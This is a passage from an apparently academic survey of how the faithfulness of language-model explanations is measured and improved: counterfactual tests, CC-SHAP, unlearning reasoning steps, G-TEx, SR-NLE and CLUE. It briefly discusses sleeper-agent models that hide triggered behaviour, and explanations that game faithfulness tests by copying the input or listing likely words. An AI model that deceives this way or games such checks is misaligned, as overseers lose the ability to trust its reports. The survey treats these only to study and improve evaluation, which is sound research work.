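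The study also didn't test whether faithfulness matters. Both kinds of explanation began with a claim about the process, namely which parts of the evidence had "the most impact" on the verdict or the certainty. But the verdict explanations were produced by prompting a model with only instructions and examples, which doesn't measure impact. Participants found the explanations useful anyway, often as summaries of the evidence. At least one participant cared about the process and reported considering whether the system's decision "was based off the evidence", but judged this by whether the decision contradicted the evidence. A verdict rationalised after the fact could easily pass that check.

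Wallat and colleagues argue that checkable evidence is not always enough. In legal research or medical question answering, the retrieved documents are complex, and deciding whether one supports a statement can require a nuanced understanding of it. They think a reader who can't easily judge this needs to know that the model used the document and didn't answer from memory. Sun's thesis concedes part of this, noting that people may find it harder to spot evidence taken out of context when the documents are longer or more complex. The participants in the fact-checking study had two short documents and were told to regard them as reasonably reliable.

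Fok agrees that most tasks don't allow easy verification, but concludes instead that explanations will then do little to help people decide. It isn't obvious that Wallat and colleagues have the stronger argument. A lawyer who learns that a judgment influenced the model's answer still doesn't know whether the model interpreted it correctly. The information would help if answers that a model draws from documents are right more often than answers it recalls and then adds a reference to. That seems likely for recent or obscure facts and less likely for famous ones, but Wallat and colleagues did not measure it, and they call for more research on how attributions affect users' trust.

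Separating the uses resolves part of the disagreement. Worledge and colleagues distinguish sources that support an output from sources in the training data that contributed to it. In their view, fact-checking and ordinary question answering need only supporting sources, while compensating authors or confirming that a model no longer depends on deleted data requires knowing which sources contributed. They think drafting legal documents needs both, because a lawyer wants to know whether the text is right and where its wording came from. They think medical question answering needs both too, so the two papers agree about the cases where checking is hardest.

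Citing faithfully can make an answer harder to check when the model doesn't need the retrieved documents to produce it. If a model answers from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and a retrieved document happens to confirm it, Wallat and colleagues would have the model cite itself or nothing. The reader then loses a document that could have verified the answer in seconds. A system could avoid this conflict by attaching the document with a label such as "supporting source, found afterwards", which gives the reader the evidence without misrepresenting where the answer came from. This would satisfy the first premise, but the system would have to identify which of its citations came afterwards.

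### Describing a computation in ordinary words

The remaining objection is that the criterion may be impossible to meet. A language model computes with very large arrays of numbers, and perhaps no ordinary sentence is true of what it does. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Levy and colleagues say that explanations can only partly capture a model's full process. If no sentence about the process is true, every explanation fails the criterion equally, and the criterion can't help anyone choose between them.

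A partial explanation can still be true. Someone can truthfully report that the kettle boiled because they switched it on, without mentioning molecules. Several claims in the hard cases are similarly coarse. A claim that a document influenced an answer, or that an agent ran the tests, is true or false even if we can't put the model's internal states into words.

The objection is much stronger against explanations that describe reasoning. When a model writes that the two sentences conflict because a woman can't make a sign while asleep, it is using human concepts of sleep and impossibility, which may not match anything in its computation. Researchers can still check parts of such an explanation, for example by changing "asleep" to "awake" and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the word mattered, but the model may only have learned that "asleep" often appears in contradictions.

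Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. As a first demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. If a word can steer a model, that is some evidence that the word corresponds to something in the model. It is much weaker evidence that a model could use such words to describe its own reasoning accurately, and readers would have to learn the words to understand the description.

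## How the faithfulness of an explanation is tested

Changing "asleep" to "awake" checks one explanation of one answer. To score a model, researchers need thousands of such changes and a rule for judging each explanation regardless of how convincing it sounds. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) proposed such a rule in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, and Yuan and colleagues and several other groups have since used it.

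### The counterfactual test

The researcher runs the model on an input and records the answer, then inserts a word or short phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the answer stays the same, the researcher drops the case. If the answer changes, the insertion evidently affected it, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the insertion. An explanation that contains none of the inserted words counts as unfaithful.

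An example from Atanasova and colleagues pairs a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony orchestra with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that the man might not be tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that a man is not a tall person. The added word changed the answer, but the explanation still mentioned only height.

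The score is a simple fraction:

*unfaithfulness rate = explanations that omit the edit ÷ edits that change the answer*

Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 edited inputs, the answer changes for 200 of them, and 110 of those 200 new explanations omit the inserted word. The unfaithfulness rate is 110 ÷ 200, or 55%. The other 800 edits don't count because they didn't change the answer, so there was no effect for an explanation to report. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, measured a similar average rate of 54.81% for the unrevised explanations of four models on three datasets.

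The measured rate of unfaithful explanations depends on the edits as well as the model. Atanasova and colleagues compared random adjectives and adverbs with insertions from a second model that they had trained to change answers. In one set-up on e-SNLI, random words changed the answer for 38.9% of test items, and the explanation omitted the inserted word in 60.4% of those cases. The trained editor changed the answer for 56.7% of items, and the explanation omitted the insertion in 46.1% of those cases. As a share of changed answers, omissions make the model look less faithful under random edits, but the trained editor exposed unfaithful explanations for more of the test items overall (26.2% against 23.5%). Two papers' rates are comparable only if the researchers edited the inputs in the same way.

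A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model based its new answer on the inserted word. The insertion might have shifted the model's focus to another part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, since the answer changed when the word was added. They expect such cases to be rare but did not check.

A word search also misses paraphrases, such as "the colour of the suit" for "blue". The researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of the inserted words. But their model, T5-base, was small and had learned to explain from short human-written examples. A current chatbot may well paraphrase more often, so the check would need repeating.

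They also proposed a companion test, which builds a new input from the explanation itself. One model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. If that was its reason, it should also answer "neutral" when the two sentences are "People are talking" and "They are having a chat." Instead, it answered that the second sentence follows from the first. On ComVE, the test flagged between 23% and 40% of explanations, depending on the model. But the researchers could build inputs for fewer than half of the e-SNLI items and found no way to build them for their third dataset.

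### Copying the input

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can get a perfect unfaithfulness rate of 0% on the counterfactual test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because the copy always contains the inserted word. In the invented example, all 200 explanations would pass, but a reader would learn nothing about which words mattered. An explanation is informative only if it mentions what influenced the answer and omits the rest.

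Some models come close to doing this without any incentive to cheat. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had an unfaithfulness rate of 24.1% on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and 29.3% on e-SNLI. Its ECQA explanations seem more faithful by this measure, but they were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had affected the answer.

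The test is also a crude measure, because it registers an effect only when an edit changes the model's choice. An edit that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the choice, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, even though its effect on the probability is far larger.

Siegel and colleagues addressed both problems with the correlational counterfactual test. For each edit, they measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift:

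*shift = ½ × the sum of the absolute changes in probability*

They then record whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, and calculate the correlation between these mentions and the size of the shift in the model's probabilities across all the edits. In one example, three people ride a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model must decide whether the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" reduced the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%. The shift is half the sum of these changes (70.1 and 70.8 percentage points), or about 0.70. In its new explanation, the model wrote that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny, which counts as a mention.

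A correlation of 1 would mean that mentions track the shifts perfectly, and 0 would mean that mentions carry no information about the shifts. A model gains nothing by copying its input into its explanations, because its mentions then never vary. On this measure, the explanations on ECQA fell from best to worst of the three datasets, with a correlation of 0.083, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, later generalized the point about copying. They proved that a model can get a perfect score on the original test even if what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what affects its answers, but that such a model's expected score on the correlational test is at most 0. They also introduced a simpler correlation that uses only whether the answer changed. It accounted for 92% of the variance in the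 full version and works for commercial models whose developers don't release probabilities.

Unlike the original test, the correlation also depends on how often explanations mention the inserted word when the answer stays the same. In the invented example, 90 of the 200 explanations that followed a changed answer mentioned the word, which is 45%. If the model also mentioned it in 360 of the 800 cases where the answer stayed the same, the rate would again be 45% and the simpler correlation would be 0. If the model mentioned it in only 40 of the 800, the correlation would be 0.48. The original test gives 55% unfaithfulness in both cases.

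But the correlation depends on how often edits change the answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of edits changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the larger models in the study. Suppose the earlier model had that rate, but still mentioned 45% of the edits that changed its answer and 5% of those that didn't. By the formula in the 2025 paper, the correlation would fall from 0.48 to 0.21, although the explanations would be just as informative as before. When few edits change the answer, the score penalises needless mentions more heavily than omissions. Qwen 2.5 72B therefore seemed more faithful when the researchers asked it for concise explanations.

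To remove this effect, Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations of several lengths. At each length, they compare the share of important edits the explanations mention with the share of unimportant ones. They combine the results into a score, F-AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones and doesn't depend on how common important edits are.

Across 75 models, larger models in the same family generally scored better on this and the other measures. The researchers warn against overinterpreting that trend. The questions tested common sense, so a model that answered them correctly probably had little need to rely on reasons that people would find odd or objectionable. The results are weaker evidence about cases in which a model's real reason is one that people would reject.

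A model could still score well on this test without giving faithful explanations. The edits insert only adjectives and adverbs, so a model trained to do well on the test could learn to list adjectives and adverbs in its explanations. The test also checks only whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so "four joyous horses are pulling a carriage" would score as well as the explanation that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny, even though the first gives "joyous" no role in the answer.

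*Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a test that looks for concepts instead. The researcher changes a concept, such as a patient's sex, throughout a question, estimates the effect on the answer, and compares this with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. This comes closer to what a reader wants to know, but it requires judging what an explanation implies. When another language model does the judging, its mistakes affect the score.

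### Removing or keeping the highlighted words

A highlight explanation contains no sentences to search, but researchers can test it by changing the input in the way it suggests. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, describes the two usual measures, which come from a benchmark called ERASER:

*comprehensiveness = probability of the answer given the full input − its probability without the highlighted words*

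*sufficiency = probability of the answer given the full input − its probability given the highlighted words alone*

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for the sentences about the sleeping woman and the woman making a shushing sign, and the highlighted words are "asleep" and "shushing". Without those words, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those words, the probability is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency, because a low score means the highlighted words were nearly enough on their own. In the version Sun and colleagues used, higher is better for both.

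The two measures can disagree when the input is redundant. If the first sentence described the woman as asleep with her eyes closed, deleting "asleep" might change little, because "eyes closed" would support the same answer. "Asleep" would then score badly on comprehensiveness, even if it contributed to the answer and would have been sufficient by itself.

Highlighting the entire input gives excellent scores on both, for much the same reason that copying the input defeats the counterfactual test. Researchers therefore need to limit or match the number of highlighted words. Also, "asleep shushing" isn't a pair of sentences, and a model may become less confident simply because it has never seen such an input. To address this, researchers can train a new model on inputs with the words removed, but they are then studying a different model from the one that gave the answer.

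Simulatability, a score based on forward simulation, measures how much better people predict the model's answers when they see its explanations. If people correctly predict 60% of the answers from the inputs alone and 75% with the explanations, simulatability is 15 percentage points. Ambsdorf describes an automated version in which a second model makes the predictions instead of people.

An explanation can raise this score by revealing the answer. Anyone who reads that a woman can't be asleep and make a sign at the same time will guess "contradiction", whether or not the model reasoned that way. Having people predict the model's answer to a changed input, such as one in which the woman is awake, would be more informative. The explanation would then help only if it correctly indicated what the model's answer depended on.

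### Comparing the inputs to the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced a measure called CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They reason that if an explanation is faithful, the parts of the input that contributed to the answer should contribute similarly to the explanation. CC-SHAP checks whether they do, without specially written edits or a search for mentions.

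The measure uses Shapley values, which estimate an input word's contribution by hiding different combinations of input words and averaging how much the word changes the probability of the output. The researcher calculates a set of these values for the answer and one for each word of the explanation, rescales each set so that its absolute values add up to 1, and averages the explanation's sets. The cosine similarity between the answer's set and this average is 1 if the proportions are identical and can be as low as −1.

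If "asleep", "shushing" and "woman" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is 0.46. This suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on different parts of the input.

CC-SHAP gives informative scores for some models that other tests can't assess. GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly responded to the edits in Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, and it scored either 0% or 100% on several faithfulness tests. CC-SHAP's main drawback is that it takes about four minutes per example.

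The measure has a serious gap, though, because it doesn't depend on what the explanation means. "The woman is asleep" and "the woman is not asleep" could draw on the same words in the same proportions, but at most one of them is right. A faithful explanation may also draw on different words from the answer, if only because a sentence needs a subject.

Ambsdorf had earlier tried a similar comparison on a model that answers questions about images. A separate component of the model writes the explanations, using the question, the predicted answer, and information from the component that produced the answer. Ambsdorf removed the inputs that would let the explanation component make up a reason from the question and answer alone, and expected the scores to rise. On one dataset they rose for the text but not for the images, and on the other they didn't rise for either. Either the changes didn't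 make the explanations more faithful or the measure failed to detect the improvement, and the experiment can't show which.

### Damaging or unlearning the reasoning

When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, researchers can edit that reasoning too. Parcalabescu and Frank describe experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with dots or inserted a mistake, and then checked whether the answer changed. If a model calculates that 3! is 6 and gives the same answer after someone changes that 6 to an 8, it probably didn't rely on the reasoning.

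These experiments show whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether the text accurately describes what influenced the answer. A justification written after the answer can't be causally faithful, but it can still be an accurate description. A chain of thought can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful if the model uses words in ways that human readers don't understand. When a model seems to ignore a planted mistake, its reasoning may still be faithful, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

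An explanation written before the answer isn't necessarily more faithful than one written after it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applied a version of the correlational test to models that answer questions about images. On one dataset, explanations written after the answer averaged 0.303 and chains of thought averaged 0.200. The explanations written afterwards scored higher in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. The evidence from text is more mixed. Llama 2 70B scored 0.411 on e-SNLI when it explained afterwards and 0.304 when it explained first, but on ComVE it scored 0.172 when it explained afterwards and 0.238 when it explained first.

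Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, intervene on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They briefly train the model to unlearn one step from a chain of thought, then ask the original question again without letting the model write out any reasoning. If the answer changes, they infer that the information in the step contributed to the original answer.

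For example, suppose a model answers that Rome is further north than New York, and one of its reasoning steps is that Rome lies at about 42 degrees north. If the model changes its answer after unlearning that step, it seems to have been using what it knew about Rome's latitude. In experiments with four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, unlearning key steps frequently changed the answer. The steps that affected the answer often weren't the ones people found plausible.

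*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the scoring rule, which counts a whole chain of thought as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. This is lenient, since a chain with nine irrelevant steps and one relevant step would pass. The test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, so it excludes the clearest cases of reasoning that made a difference, where writing out the steps changed the answer.

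A more basic worry is that unlearning may disturb other things the model knows. Tutek and colleagues' training includes a constraint meant to limit such side effects, but the model might still change its answer about Rome because the training made it worse at geography or at comparing numbers. As a control, the model could unlearn an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about the rules of chess. If the answer changed about as often, the original score would be weak evidence about the reasoning.

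### The self-consistency argument

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of the existing tests measures faithfulness. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that led to the model's answer.
2. The tests change what goes into a model and compare what comes out, without examining the process in between.
3. Different internal processes can produce the same outputs on every input that researchers try.
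4. In some of these processes, what produces the explanation has little to do with what produced the answer.
5. Therefore, consistent outputs do not establish that an explanation is faithful, and the tests measure only self-consistency.

They support the fourth premise by noting that a model might use different parameters to answer and to explain. They also mention "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. They compare a researcher who uses these tests to a police officer questioning a suspect. The officer may need many hours to find an inconsistency, and a suspect whose story has held up so far may still be lying.

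They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. On e-SNLI, one test rated the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as faithful in 1% of cases and another in 65%.

Siegel and colleagues offer the best reply, arguing that these tests do reveal something about the process. When inserting "joyous" shifts the model's probabilities, researchers learn that the process depends on that word in that context. Checking whether the explanation reflects this dependence compares it with a fact about how the model reached its answer, even though researchers discovered that fact from the outside.

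This seems right, and it undermines the last step of the argument. A test can provide evidence about faithfulness without fully establishing it. If separate parameters produce the answer and the explanation, we have a reason to doubt the explanation, but it can still be accurate, just as a radiologist can accurately describe a fracture she didn't cause. The definition that Parcalabescu and Frank accept depends on that accuracy.

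The tests may disagree even if some of them do measure faithfulness, because they check different things. The test that gave 1% checks whether the model's reasoning mentions a planted hint, and the one that gave 65% checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word. A model could be accurate about one influence and inaccurate about another. Given this disagreement, no single score can represent a model's faithfulness in general.

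Two parts of the argument still hold. Passing a test on some inputs is only inductive evidence about other inputs, and that evidence is weak if the model might behave differently in the cases that matter most. Also, editing the input shows that a word such as "asleep" affected the answer, but not what part it played in the reasoning. So the tests can support an explanation's claims about which inputs influenced the answer, but they provide much less support for its account of the reasoning.

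Failing a test is more informative than passing one, even on Parcalabescu and Frank's view, because they regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness. Failure is still not conclusive, given the problems with paraphrases and shifts of focus.

Looking inside the model might help with what remains. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) responds to the argument by replacing Shapley values with activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to see which affect the output. The paper presents this as a closer test of true faithfulness. However, Siegel and colleagues warn that a test isn't reliable just because it uses internal values. They cite a method that uses those values to detect when a model gives an answer it "knows" is untrue. Later researchers found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.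 Parcalabescu and Frank are similarly cautious about CC-SHAP, which they describe as a step towards measuring faithfulness but still a measure of self-consistency.

### What the tests presuppose

All of these tests need an answer that researchers can separate from its explanation. This is easy when the answer is one of three labels, because any change is obvious and the model assigns each label a probability. If the answer is a paragraph, someone has to decide whether a reworded version is a different answer. CC-SHAP can handle longer answers because it averages contributions over the words of the output, but researchers still have to mark where the answer ends and the explanation begins.

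Most of the tests also need a change that affects the model's output. If 1.4% of edits change the answer, a researcher needs more than 14,000 edits to collect 200 usable cases. The correlational test can use edits that only shift the probabilities, but it reveals little if nearly all the shifts are close to zero. Comprehensiveness requires that deleting the highlighted words removes the information they carried, but the same information may appear elsewhere in the text. The unlearning test requires the training to remove one reasoning step and little else. The basic form of simulatability avoids the problem because it does not change the input. CC-SHAP needs no specially chosen edit, though its estimates depend on how the model responds when words are hidden.

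The counterfactual tests also assume that researchers can detect when an explanation mentions the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues search for the word and its other forms. This works well for a word like "exultantly", which is unlikely to appear by chance, but less well for a common word, and it fails if the model writes "happy" instead of "joyous". Highlights and CC-SHAP avoid this problem by using scores for input words, and the unlearning test avoids it by checking only the answer.

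## Methods that make explanations more faithful

One remedy for explanations that fail the counterfactual test because they omit words that changed the answer is to identify those words and get the model to write about them. Graph-guided generation builds the words into the model, while self-critique gives them to the model as feedback on a draft. CLUE explains why a model is unsure using phrases that agree or conflict. Other researchers train models on the results of faithfulness tests.

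### Guiding the explanation with a graph

Yuan and colleagues call their method G-TEx. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict only the label, such as "contradiction".
2. Extract highlights from this model. Language models contain attention heads, components that control how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. The researchers find the head in the last layer that contributed most to the label. A word's score is the average attention it receives from the other words, and a pair's score is the average attention between its two words. To find phrase pairs, an algorithm looks for clusters of strongly linked words.
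3. Turn the highlights into a graph. Each word of the input is a point, and lines connect the top 30% of single words or word pairs. Phrase pairs are few, so the graph includes them all.
4. Insert a layer that reads the graph three quarters of the way up the encoder, the part of T5 or BART that processes the input. Then fine-tune the whole model to write the correct label followed by an explanation that a person wrote.

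Inside the model, each word has a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The main version of the graph layer updates it like this:

*new vector = σ(W × [the word's vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors])*

W is a table of numbers learned during training, and σ is a simple non-linear function. If the graph links "asleep" and "shushing", the new vector for "asleep" contains information about "shushing", which should make the conflict between them easier to write about.

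Training does not penalise an explanation for leaving out a linked word. The model learns to imitate human explanations, and the graph only makes some words more prominent. The highlights also come from the label-only model rather than the one that produces the final answer and explanation. Because the graph feeds into both, G-TEx changes how the model reaches its answer as well as how it explains that answer.

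For the evaluation, Yuan and colleagues made 16 edited versions of each item by inserting random adjectives. They counted an item as unfaithful if at least one edit changed the answer and the new explanation omitted the adjective. Total unfaithfulness is the share of items counted as unfaithful. With T5 on e-SNLI, phrase pairs reduced it from 17.68% to 10.08%. With BART on ComVE, single words reduced it from 70.50% to 58.32%.

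An item can't fail unless an edit changes its answer, so total unfaithfulness also falls when the model's answers become more stable:

*total unfaithfulness = share of items whose answer changes × share of those items with an omission*

Most of BART's gain on ComVE came from its answers changing less often. The share of items whose answer changed fell from about 77% to 66%, while the omission rate among those items fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%. If the omission rate had stayed the same, total unfaithfulness would still have dropped to about 60%. On e-SNLI, better explanations account for more than half of T5's improvement.

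The same arithmetic helps explain why the method seemed to backfire with T5 on ComVE. Total unfaithfulness was 76.94% with word pairs and 76.39% with phrase pairs, compared with 68.96% for plain fine-tuning. Omissions were slightly less common, but the answer changed for about 88% and 85% of items respectively, up from 75%, so the graph had apparently made the models' answers easier to change. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pairs are less useful on ComVE because every input begins with the same question, which makes links between the question and the statements uninformative. In an appendix, they take low p-values as evidence that all of their variants were significantly less unfaithful than plain fine-tuning, but that can't be right for these two, whose totals were higher.

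These setbacks may not be robust. When the researchers tried two other kinds of graph layer, phrase pairs scored 68.15% and 71.77%, compared with 73.73% for the plain fine-tuned model.

On the multiple-choice questions of ECQA, the best T5 variant reduced total unfaithfulness from 24.80% to 21.18%. BART's explanations failed the test in every case, with or without the graph, so its results cannot be used to judge whether the method helped. BART's accuracy on ECQA also fell in seven of the nine graph variants, from 56.9% to as low as 41.8%. On e-SNLI, by contrast, T5's accuracy rose from 84.5% to about 90%.

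It's also unclear how much the graph adds to the highlights. Yuan and colleagues tested a simpler method, appending a sentence to the input that listed the important words. With T5 on e-SNLI and words from phrase pairs, this reduced total unfaithfulness to 13.19%, achieving more than half of the graph's improvement. But with words from word pairs, the list raised unfaithfulness to 20.60%, while the graph lowered it to 11.00%. The graph seems to be a more reliable way to use the same information.

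Three PhD students rated 100 explanations from each of several T5 models on a scale from 1 to 7. On e-SNLI, overall quality averaged 6.28 for plain fine-tuning and between 6.06 and 6.37 for the graph variants. The raters often disagreed, so these small differences mean little, but the ratings don't suggest that the graph made explanations much harder to read.

G-TEx takes little compute to run. The graph layer adds at most 0.28% to the number of parameters, and extracting the highlights takes about 14 milliseconds for the longest inputs. Its harder requirements are a dataset of human explanations and the ability to alter and retrain the model.

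### Having the model revise its explanation

Wang and Atanasova wanted to improve explanations without training. In their method, SR-NLE, a model answers a question and explains its answer in about two short sentences. It then receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, repeating this up to three times. The answer stays fixed throughout, so the feedback, unlike the graph, can improve the explanation without changing what it explains.

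One kind of feedback is a critique that the model writes itself. It is prompted to assess whether the explanation reflects its actual reasoning and what to add or change. The other kind is a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. The model must work these words into the explanation without listing or quoting them.

The researchers tried three ways of choosing the words. The simplest was to ask the model to rate each word's importance from 1 to 100. The other two were attribution methods, which calculate scores from the model's attention or from integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how the output responds as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text. Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, so the scores have to be combined:

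*score of a word = Σ |attribution of token i to answer token j|, summed over every token i in the word and every token j in the answer*

Suppose the answer is a single token and the model splits "shushing" into "shush" and "ing", with attributions of 0.3 and −0.1. The word's score is the sum of the absolute values, 0.4. The formula ignores signs because a word that counts strongly against an answer is also important, and because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel out. However, rare words tend to split into more tokens, which gives them more values to add up, so an unusual inserted adjective could score higher for reasons unrelated to its influence.

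Wang and Atanasova tested the method on 1,000 items each from ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and GPT-4o generated 20 edits for each item. After three rounds, the average unfaithfulness rates were:

| Explanation | Unfaithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| First draft | 54.81% |
| Most typical of 20 drafts | 49.74% |
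| Revised after free-text critique | 47.58% |
| Revised with words the model rated as important | 37.23% |
| Revised with words chosen by integrated gradients | 36.30% |
| Revised with words chosen by attention | 36.02% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, which brought the attention version to 38.48%. The gains varied widely between models. On e-SNLI, the rate for Qwen fell from 42.90% to 19.10%, while Falcon's fell only from 22.44% to 18.21%, and free-text critique left Falcon slightly worse than before.

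The free-text result suggests that asking a model whether its explanation is faithful achieves little, since this did only about two points better than generating 20 explanations and choosing the most typical. Yet when the model rated individual words, its ratings worked almost as well as scores computed from its internal values. Wang and Atanasova conclude that models can identify what mattered to their own answers. That is possible, but all three methods may just be picking out conspicuous words, and an adjective inserted at random is often conspicuous. Their experiments don't include a control that gives the model five random nouns and adjectives as feedback, which would help to distinguish these possibilities.

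The explanations also grew longer with each round, even though the prompts asked for a similar length. Longer explanations mention more words, which can raise their score on this test, and copying the entire input gets a perfect score. Length could therefore account for part of the 19-point gain from important words, and the researchers did not compare explanations of equal length. It can't be the only factor, because free-text critique produced the longest explanations and the smallest improvement.

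The feedback also closely resembles the test. The model receives a list of words to include, and the test checks whether the explanation includes a particular word. Wang and Atanasova have a reasonable defence against the charge that this is circular. Their scoring methods have no information about which word the researchers inserted, so if an attribution method puts that word in the top five, the explanation improves because it includes a word that did change the answer.

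That defence applies only to the inserted word. The other four words on the list may have had no influence, and the test doesn't penalise an explanation for mentioning them. In a smaller experiment, unfaithfulness kept falling as the list grew from one word to nine. Longer lists may cover more of the important words, but they are also more likely to include the inserted word by chance. For an input of 25 words, a random list of five would include it one time in five. The correlational test would be a better check because it also counts needless mentions. Neither test would show whether the revised explanation gives the word the right role.

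Wang and Atanasova compare their best failure rates with those of G-TEx, for example 18.21% against 33.25% on e-SNLI. They caution that differences in the edits and data could have affected the comparison. The two papers also count failures differently. In G-TEx, an item fails if any of its edits exposes an omission, while Wang and Atanasova count each edit separately. Suppose three edits change an item's answer, and each new explanation has an independent 20% chance of omitting the edit. Counting each edit separately gives an expected failure rate of 20%, but the item has a 49% chance of failing under G-TEx's rule. So the gap between 18.21% and 33.25% doesn't establish which method produces more faithful explanations.

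### Explaining uncertainty about conflicting evidence

Fact-checkers often have sources that disagree, and a verdict with a percentage attached doesn't show where they disagree. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) therefore developed CLUE to explain why a model is uncertain about a claim. The model takes the claim and two or three passages of evidence as input and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral.

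CLUE measures uncertainty as entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities P of the three verdicts:

*uncertainty = −Σ P × log P*

If the three verdicts have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.39. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, it is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10, which occurs when all three verdicts are equally likely.

The next stage uses the model's attention to find phrase pairs, much as G-TEx does, but it pairs phrases between the two passages as well as between the claim and each passage. For example, if the claim is that tea prevents colds, it might pair "fewer colds" from a passage about tea drinkers with "no difference in infection rates" from the other passage. A separate language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, then labels each pair as agreement, disagreement or unrelated.

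One version of CLUE then puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt with three worked examples and instructs the model to explain how the pairs affect its confidence. The other version adds attention steering. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the attention on every token outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 and rescales the result. A head that originally gave half of its attention to the phrases now gives them 99%. Neither version requires training.

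Sun and colleagues measured faithfulness with a version of the correlational counterfactual test that uses the change in the model's entropy instead of the shift in the answer's probabilities. They tested three models of 9 to 14 billion parameters on 600 claims from each of two fact-checking datasets. As a baseline, they asked the models for conflicting or supporting phrases without supplying any, which produced correlations between −0.130 and −0.028. The correlations rose to between 0.005 and 0.089 with the CLUE prompt, and to between 0.020 and 0.102 with steering.

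The improvement was consistent, but the final correlations were small. Even a correlation of 0.102 means that mentions account for only about 1% of the variance in how much the inserted words affected uncertainty. The models' explanations also often left out the phrases they were given, which limits the benefit of choosing the right highlights. At best, the explanations mentioned 44% of the supplied pairs. OLMo had the lowest share of the three models, between 8% and 23%.

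This test also measures only faithfulness to the model's uncertainty, not to its answer. If an edit moves the model from 90% "supports" to 90% "refutes", with the remaining 10% split evenly both times, the entropy doesn't change. An explanation that omits the edit may still be faithful to the model's uncertainty, but it won't explain why the verdict reversed.

Twelve people ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the baseline prompt and one from each of the two versions of CLUE. They put a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 67.8% of the time. Because CLUE supplied two of the three explanations, random rankings would have put it first about 67% of the time. By this measure, the participants modestly preferred CLUE for helpfulness and barely preferred it for overall quality. Sun and colleagues also report that each version separately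 ranked above the baseline.

Steering produced the highest faithfulness scores, but participants slightly preferred the overall quality of explanations from the prompt alone. This preference may be because steering keeps the model close to the extracted phrases, some of which are awkward fragments, while the unsteered model can add other points that readers find important.

The evidence for this trade-off is thin. The participants saw explanations from only one model, Qwen, and steering had improved its correlations by only 0.013 on one dataset and 0.027 on the other. Agreement among the participants was moderate to low. Even if they preferred smoother text to awkward fragments, that wouldn't show that faithful explanations are inherently less pleasant to read, because extracting better phrases might fix the awkwardness.

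### Training on the results of tests

The methods so far give a model important words each time it explains something. A developer might prefer to train the model to explain faithfully without this help. A reward model that sees only the text can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, as Ferreira and colleagues note, so the training signal has to come from an experiment on the model being trained or from an attribution method.

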